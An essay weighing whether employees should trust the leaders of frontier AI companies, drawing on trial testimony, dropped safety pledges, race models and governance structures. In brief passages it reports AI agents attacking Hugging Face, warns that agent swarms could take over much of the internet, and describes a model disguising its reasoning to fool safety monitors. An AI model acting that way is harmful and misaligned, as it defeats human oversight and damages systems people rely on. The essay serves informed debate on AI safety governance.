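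Amodei used this kind of argument in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the reply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June so that selected partners could strengthen their cyberdefences, which gave up much of a several-month lead. He also said the company's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate biology that competitors advertise their laxer ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* reports that Anthropic was at the time the only major AI company to openly support SB 53, a California law on AI transparency.

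These were real sacrifices, as thezvi agrees, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The larger problem is that Amodei chose which examples to list. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research, which Amodei regards as ordinary business. Both men could keep adding examples, and it is hard to weigh safety measures such as biology filters against the building of data centres.

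A promise avoids some of this, because it fixes what the leader has to do before anyone knows how hard that will be. But it is little evidence that the leader can be trusted until keeping it becomes hard. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic's commitments "have held up pretty well" and compared them favourably with the record of other companies. At the time, Anthropic was at the second of its safety levels, and the most demanding parts of its policy had yet to apply.

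### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, told Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a video call that the board had fired him. 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) recounts this from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. The board's public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

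The board's charge about the leader's honesty was serious because a board can only supervise what it hears about. But the board gave no examples, so employees had to weigh what they knew of the leader against an accusation they could not check.

The company nearly collapsed. Microsoft, its main backer, offered to hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other staff. The remaining directors discussed a merger that would put Anthropic in charge. The vast majority of employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and many threatened to leave. Four days after the firing, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him later left.

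Two of the signatures make the letter hard to read as a vote of confidence in Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about his management, yet 凤凰网 reports that she signed first. Sutskever also signed, which he later called a "Hail Mary" to stop the company from being destroyed, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. The letter is good evidence that employees wanted OpenAI to survive and thought it needed Altman, but not that he had been candid with the board, because few of the signers could have known whether he had.

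The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded that the firing followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The finding counts in his favour, but it would count for more if OpenAI had published more than a summary. The finding also doesn't establish whether the particular things he told the board were true.

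### Testimony under oath

More detail came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival xAI. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying its founding as a nonprofit. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page document about Altman's conduct. Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that he prepared it at the board's request. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", which included setting executives against one another. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

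Murati's evidence bears most directly on safety. She testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". This is one person's account of a conversation, but an employee who depends on executives to report the results of safety reviews should find it more worrying than complaints about office politics.

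Altman testified that he believes he is honest and trustworthy. When Musk's lawyer asked him about what former colleagues had said, Altman repeatedly replied that he had not seen their testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

Others supported Altman. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attack on him "character assassination". Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's dismissal, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Documents showed that Altman held investments worth billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI, and he said he generally stepped aside when there might be a conflict. These details come from CNA's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*.

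An advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The trial therefore neither cleared Altman nor proved him a liar.

An employee therefore has to weigh the testimony herself. Sutskever and Murati had long discussed Altman's behaviour with each other, so their accounts are not fully independent, and both now run their own AI companies. But Murati had sent Altman a private memo criticising his leadership in September 2022, long before the lawsuit, and Sutskever testified against him while holding a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. Achiam's good experience is compatible with Murati's complaint that Altman said opposite things to different people.

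Together, this evidence gives an OpenAI employee good reason to doubt Altman's honesty, but much less reason to conclude he doesn't care about safety. If he tells her a model has passed review, she should ask to see the review.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped Amodei's most important promise, its 2023 commitment to pause dangerous AI development. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

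Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the situation the company fears, in which careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between breaking it and falling behind. A sympathetic reader will see this as an honest, early warning, while a suspicious one will conclude that Anthropic kept the promise only while it was easy to keep. Either way, the rivalry was foreseeable in 2023, which raises a question about Anthropic's judgement.

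The old promise was weaker than most people thought. Williams and Freund trace how an escape clause in a footnote changed between versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause makes dropping the pledge less of a breach, but it also makes the earlier impression more misleading. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression of a company binding itself to the mast. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

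Their overall verdict is still fairly favourable. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They think it is better to be open about constraints than to retain a commitment nobody will follow, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. An employee who relies on the promise is therefore trusting the leaders to be honest about how far ahead the company is.

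### How far trust should fall

Invented numbers can help to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose an employee is 70 per cent confident that her leaders are trustworthy. She thinks trustworthy leaders would drop such a pledge with a probability of 30 per cent, and untrustworthy ones with a probability of 80 per cent. Out of 100 companies like hers, 70 would have trustworthy leaders, and 21 of those would drop the pledge. The other 30 would have untrustworthy leaders, and 24 of those would drop it. Of the 45 companies that drop it, 21 have trustworthy leaders, so her trust should fall to about 47 per cent:

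`(0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.47`

If competition is so fierce that even trustworthy leaders would drop the pledge 60 per cent of the time, the calculation becomes 0.42 ÷ 0.66, and her trust falls only to about 64 per cent. Much of the argument about Anthropic is over which of these figures is closer to the truth. Williams and Freund think the competitive problem is real. The head of Google DeepMind has expressed a similar concern, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, though he has his own commercial reasons to say so. But Anthropic's delay in November suggests that a company under heavy pressure can still stop for some weeks.

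The 80 per cent figure is just as open to question. A cynical leader might prefer to keep an impressive pledge with an escape clause in the footnotes, because it brings good publicity with little sacrifice. If untrustworthy leaders would drop the pledge only half the time, while trustworthy ones under pressure would drop it 60 per cent of the time, her trust should rise slightly, to about 74 per cent. That reading seems too generous, since Anthropic did escape a real constraint, but it explains how the same decision can raise one sensible person's trust and lower another's.

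The calculation covers only what the decision reveals about the leaders. Dropping the pledge also made it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, as Williams and Freund warn, and that would be true even if its leaders were completely trustworthy.

### The draft federal bill

Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that safety needs rules that bind every developer. The rules it asks for are therefore a good test of whether that defence is sincere. In June 2026, Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

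In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable, imminent, and would involve over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

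Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that the government would also have to prove that no milder measure would work, and that each order would expire after 45 days. He is unsure whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent. Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

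Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill. He said that the damage threshold came from existing California law, that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. The draft would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi rejects most of Cimino's defence but calls this provision a big improvement.

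Experts disagreed sharply about the draft bill. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called it "astonishingly bad", and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. Bullock also saw an innocent reason for weakening the shutdown power, because a hostile president could abuse it. Anthropic has reason to fear this, since the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June.

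That explains the limits on federal power better than the limits on the states. As Wiblin points out, a company afraid of one president could have left more authority with California, or let state attorneys general go to the same court. The bill is therefore some evidence that Anthropic protects its own freedom of action more than its public statements suggest. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, since companies often propose compromises that fall short of what they say they want.

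Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also thanked Calvin for his criticism and answered it in detail, which many chief executives would not have done. Cimino promised to revise the language on state powers, but only after the leak. Wiblin thinks the promised revisions still leave the states without the power to stop a dangerous model, which he considers the most important issue. An employee should check what the next draft contains.

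### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Musk trial exposed OpenAI's leaders to scrutiny that few executives face, and Anthropic publishes enough promises that critics can catch it breaking them. An employee at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI may have less evidence about their leaders, but that is not a reason to trust those leaders more.

In February 2025, Google also dropped a pledge from its AI principles, which had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. His reasoning resembles Anthropic's, so anyone who lowered their trust in Amodei over his dropped pledge should lower their trust in Hassabis similarly. Google's later contract with the Pentagon is also evidence about its leaders' values, but neither episode is much evidence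 of whether Hassabis tells his staff the truth about test results.

Meta's political spending is a better guide to its leaders than their speeches. The company put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to a reporter quoted by thezvi, who describes the money as spent to oppose regulation. Spending that much shows what the company wants badly enough to pay for. It doesn't prove bad faith, because a leader can sincerely believe that regulation would do harm. The refund could reflect a change of mind or just a losing campaign.

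At the trial, OpenAI portrayed Musk as having wanted control of the organisation for himself, while Musk said he was defending a charity's mission. He also missed the closing arguments despite the judge's order to remain available. For an xAI engineer, the company's record on its safety promises is more useful evidence than Musk's conduct in court. xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework and published one that August. The three-month delay was a small failure, but it is some evidence of how reliably the company keeps those promises.

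### How the judgement goes wrong

Employees can mistake loyalty to a leader for evidence that the leader is trustworthy. Colleagues who have worked through a crisis together tend to defend one another, and OpenAI's 2023 staff letter shows how quickly fear of losing the company can displace the question of whether Altman was honest. An employee can guard against this by asking how she would react to the same facts at a rival company. If an OpenAI engineer would be troubled to hear that Amodei had misdescribed a safety review, she should be equally troubled by Murati's testimony about Altman.

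An employee whose shares would pay off her mortgage has a strong reason to find her leaders trustworthy, and she may not notice its influence. It helps to write down in advance what would change her mind, such as a false statement about a test or the punishment of a colleague who raised a concern. OpenAI's use until 2024 of exit agreements that restricted criticism, and its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, would both have been reasons to revisit such a list. Owning shares in a competitor would bias her against her leaders instead.

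Rivals also spread rumours. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Amodei answered with a long post defending the company's approach, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). An employee should give very little weight to a remark relayed this way until she can find someone who heard it. Formal accusations can fail too. In June, a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of its former engineers to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Still, a rival's motives don't make an accusation false, and Murati's sworn account became public only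 because Musk sued.

A related mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the employee in the calculation lowers her trust to 47 per cent when she reads the new policy, then makes the same adjustment again when a friend complains about it. Her trust would fall to about 25 per cent without her having learned anything new.

Charm, or the lack of it, is a poor guide to whether a leader can be trusted. In *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks*, Thubron reports that during the June talks, one person familiar with the calls praised a co-founder of Anthropic for not being "a weirdo like Dario". Being awkward on the phone has no bearing on whether a man keeps his promises. The same sources also complained that Amodei did not listen to the administration's concerns, which would be relevant if true, though officials in a dispute with him are hardly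 neutral judges. Altman is charming, by contrast. He persuaded Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and afterwards some of Amodei's team, who then worked at OpenAI, thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them, according to 凤凰网. Altman denies misleading people in business. An employee who leaves a meeting with him feeling reassured should write down what he promised and compare notes with whoever was in the meeting before hers.

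## Whether safety depends on the leaders' character

An engineer who distrusts her company's leaders still has to work out how much more dangerous their character makes the company. It could matter a great deal, because a few executives decide when to train and release models. Others think incentives determine what a company does, so any chief executive facing the same rivals and investors would act roughly as the present one does, and one who refused would lose customers or the job. A third view puts more weight on the board and other institutions around the leader, and on the company's safety culture, meaning the shared habits that guide how staff treat danger when no rule applies.

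Suppose Ruth thinks her company would impose a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe under trustworthy leaders and a 3 per cent chance under untrustworthy ones. If her trust in them falls from 70 to 47 per cent, as in the earlier calculation, her estimate of the risk rises from 1.6 to about 2.1 per cent. But if competition would push trustworthy leaders into nearly the same decisions as untrustworthy ones, so that the two figures are 1 and 1.2 per cent, her estimate rises only from 1.06 to about 1.11 per cent. Her doubts about the leaders would then add little to her complicity, because most of the risk she had to justify would exist whoever was in charge.

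Employees sometimes use the incentive view to excuse a leader they distrust. The view also undermines a common defence of staying, that their company has better leaders than its rivals, because better leaders make no difference if competition decides everything.

### What studies of ordinary companies found

Nobody has run an experiment on the character of AI executives, so the best evidence comes from other industries. *Managing with Style* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, followed slightly over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American firms, about 600 firms in all, between 1969 and 1999. Following managers between firms helps to separate their habits from the firms' own. Bertrand and Schoar first explained each firm's policies using the firm, the year and facts such as its size. Adding the manager's identity raised the share of variation they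 could explain by a little over four percentage points on average, and by more for some decisions, such as acquisitions and cost-cutting. Managers seem to carry a style with them, but the firm and its circumstances account for much more of the variation.

Even this may overstate a manager's effect, because boards choose managers whose style suits a change they already want. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) found no unusually large changes in policy after chief executives left for reasons unconnected with the firm's direction, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. They did find such changes after boards had forced the chief executive out.

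Markus Fitza (2014) raised the more basic problem that luck can be mistaken for a chief executive's influence. Suppose a company's results each year are pure chance and every chief executive serves for five years. Some will have a good five years and others a bad five years, so who was in charge will appear to explain about 20 per cent of the variation in results, even though none of them made any difference. Fitza compared the effects that earlier researchers had measured in large American companies with what chance alone would produce. He concluded that most of the measured effect could be luck, leaving chief executives to account for roughly 5 per cent of the differences in performance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) disputed this and, using a different statistical method, found an effect well above chance, so the size of the effect is still unsettled.

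These studies are all about business policy and performance, but Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) studied misconduct, which is closer to what Ruth worries about. They used background checks to find which chief executives and finance chiefs had legal records, and which owned luxuries such as expensive cars and boats. They then compared firms that American regulators had accused of fraud with similar firms that regulators had not accused. Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. Those with expensive tastes were not, but under chief executives with such tastes, other insiders became more likely to commit fraud, honest reporting errors were more common, and boards tended to monitor less closely. The study covers only frauds that regulators caught, and executives' expensive tastes may accompany weak controls without causing them. Still, it suggests that a leader's character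 can affect safety through what the leader tolerates in others.

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined 136 studies of unethical choices at work. Personal traits, such as a willingness to manipulate people, had modest correlations with unethical choices, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. The workplace mattered at least as much. People behaved worse where the organisation encouraged self-interest, and better where it enforced its code of conduct. Having a code made little difference once the researchers took other factors into account. Many of the studies asked people what they would do in a hypothetical case, and most concerned ordinary staff. Still, an employee at a frontier developer should probably give more weight to whether the company enforced its safety policy the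 last time a team broke it than to how good the policy is.

These findings apply only loosely to AI companies. The typical manager in Bertrand and Schoar's sample answered to shareholders who could remove him, whereas founders with special voting rights run several AI companies, so their personal qualities may have more effect. Fierce competition reduces that effect. Return on assets can also be measured every year, while a catastrophe is a single rare event. This makes it even harder to separate a leader's influence from chance, the problem Fitza raised, since a serious accident could happen in a careful leader's first month but not for several years under a reckless one.

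### A race in which every leader acts alike

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the incentive view. It models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

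A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The last variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *s* × *e* × ε/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

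`s = μ ÷ (e × n)`

Safety can't go above 1, so teams take full precautions whenever the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

The calculation changes if teams know their own capability, because strong teams can then afford more precautions than weak ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety depends on how far ahead it is, and equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. Putting *μ* = 1 into the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives these chances of disaster:

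| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams increases it in every row here, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

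The odd result is that teams are safest when they don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that learns it is barely ahead has a reason to cut corners. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies compete less if they discover they are far apart, but more dangerously if they discover they are close. The second effect looks more relevant at the moment because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another.

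The rule for the leading team also resembles Anthropic's current promise to delay a dangerous AI model only while the company has a clear lead. In the theoretical model, a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic's November delay shows that real companies are not quite that careless.

The model is circular as evidence against the importance of character, though, because it assumes that leaders act alike. Its teams differ in skill but all want the same things. The same equations can show what happens if one leader is different. Suppose that one team's leader, in the two-team race with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, insists on complete safety regardless of the team's chance of winning. If the rival carries on as before, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to about 44 per cent. But if the rival knows about the commitment and believes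 it, the rival can win fairly often without cutting safety so much. Its best choice of safety level then rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent.

A careful leader can therefore do a lot of good even if they usually lose the race, if rivals can see their caution and respond to it. The effect would be smaller with several rivals, because they would still be racing one another.

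The model also has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, when several companies had AI models of similar strength. If any of these companies can cause a catastrophe, one careful leader removes one source of danger regardless of what the others do. An employee's complicity depends on the risk she contributes to, and that risk would be smaller at the careful leader's company.

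### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei (2026) accepted much of the incentive view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the simple models of the time. He argued that even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk.

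He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Under the race model, that is a sensible place to begin, because rivals can respond to a company's caution only if they can verify it.

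Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same measure, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the general idea but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the proposal a distraction and said that if experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Nvidia sells most of the chips these companies train on, so it would lose money from a slowdown.

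The second step may also be illegal. Competition regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less, because cartels do the same thing to raise prices. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and shared safety information could reduce catastrophic risk, but that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies even when cooperation would clearly help. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, he warned that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination will need government support. A leader who sincerely wants a joint slowdown may therefore be unable to arrange one.

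Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a handful of unregulated companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce terrible outcomes, but concludes that nobody should let Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when the essay appeared, so it would have benefited from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position. Karpf thinks this is a problem even if Amodei's concern is genuine, and wants regulation to change what is profitable.

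In November Amodei renewed his call for binding law, arguing that one company that refused to comply could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The difference might show how much less cautiously a leader acts under competition than he says he would prefer. He might also have proposed the longer wait as an opening position in a negotiation, or to allow for larger jumps in capability than Anthropic has made so far.

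Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares fits the first reading better. As thezvi interprets the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company told investors that it would not pace the frontier on its own beyond the evaluators, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Companies have to warn investors about risks to the business, so the filing naturally stresses competition. But it gives little reason to expect Anthropic's leaders to stop when others don't.

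Amodei thinks one company can change what the others do, through what he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick adoption of outside evaluators could be an example, though OpenAI was also under heavy pressure after Hugging Face. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His larger objection is that a company leading the race to the top also makes everyone else race harder to build superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. An employee who relies on the race to the top has to believe that the copied safety practices outweigh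 the lost time, though nobody has measured either.

### What the foundation and the trust can do

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have set up bodies that are supposed to restrain their leaders. OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has controlled the business, now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation appoints the directors and can remove them, and its safety and security committee can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that on safety questions the directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

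These powers are strong on paper, but most of the same people sit on both boards, so the directors are largely supervising themselves. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was an exception when the restructuring took effect, because he joined only the foundation's board.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It can elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace directors until the board was willing to dismiss him.

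The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it, so with all seven remaining, four could decide. The share also covers the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would therefore be most useful if the founders and their staff disagreed, and least useful if everyone at the company wanted to go ahead.

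KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, on its nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both may be good at asking hard questions about risk, but since neither is an AI researcher, they will depend heavily on what management tells them, much as Ruth does.

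Such a body is known to have acted against a chief executive only once, when OpenAI's board, under the company's earlier structure, dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the dismissal did not last. There is no public record of the present foundation overruling OpenAI's management, or of Anthropic's trust removing a director. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its board unanimously backed management.

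That record is hard to interpret because a body that never intervenes may be weak, or the leaders may avoid proposals they expect it to reject. The 2023 episode suggests weakness, since it showed that legal authority gives a body little power when staff and investors can threaten to move the company's work elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar threat, and the company now has public shareholders too.

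At the other developers, no independent body can replace the board for the sake of safety. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls xAI. At Google DeepMind, Hassabis answers to Alphabet, whose two founders together hold most of its votes. An xAI engineer who doubts Musk's judgement should therefore give that doubt more weight than she would if somebody could overrule him.

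### How far the companies differ

If incentives alone determined how safely AI companies act, competing companies would have similar safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, ranging from how they test for dangerous abilities to how they treat whistleblowers.

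| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The gap between a C+ and a D suggests that companies have some freedom to choose. Meta's D is especially hard to explain on the incentive view, because the company earns huge profits from advertising and can afford caution better than a start-up can. Its leaders' priorities may explain the grade, but so may the company's habits or its late start in hiring safety researchers.

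However, no company scored above a D on plans for keeping control of AI much smarter than people. Companies seem to differ on moderately demanding measures, such as publishing test results, but to be similar on the hardest problem. This fits the incentive view fairly well, though it fits equally well with Hubinger's complaint that nobody knows how to solve the problem, in which case even a leader of perfect character would have no plan.

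The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a secretive company may look worse than it is, and one that presents itself well may look better. They date from before the break-ins of 2026. They also don't measure candour. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same grade, even though much more sworn testimony questions Altman's honesty than Amodei's. A C+ therefore doesn't resolve the concerns Murati raised.

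### Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and blamed its culture in an *Atlantic* essay published in early October. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (its policy on catastrophic risks) and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that a company that learns by trial and error is bound to have failures from time to time, and that those failures are growing as the models become more capable. He therefore thinks AI companies should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning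 and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He says that, as far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

Several layers of safeguards protect better than one if they don't all share the same weakness. For example, if two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a hundred and fail independently, both will miss only one in ten thousand. If the same weakness defeats both, they will still miss one in a hundred. This is a worry with AI because a model that learns to disguise its reasoning may fool every monitor that reads it. Engineers at a nuclear plant know most of the ways a reactor can fail, but Robinson accepts that nobody has this knowledge about advanced AI. He told the journalist Ezra Klein, in remarks that thezvi reprints, that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one.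 He wants new research before companies build much more capable systems.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said it was strengthening the security of its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. OpenAI has paused training and cancelled a release. But most of the measures Pusateri listed came after something went wrong, a habit Robinson criticises.

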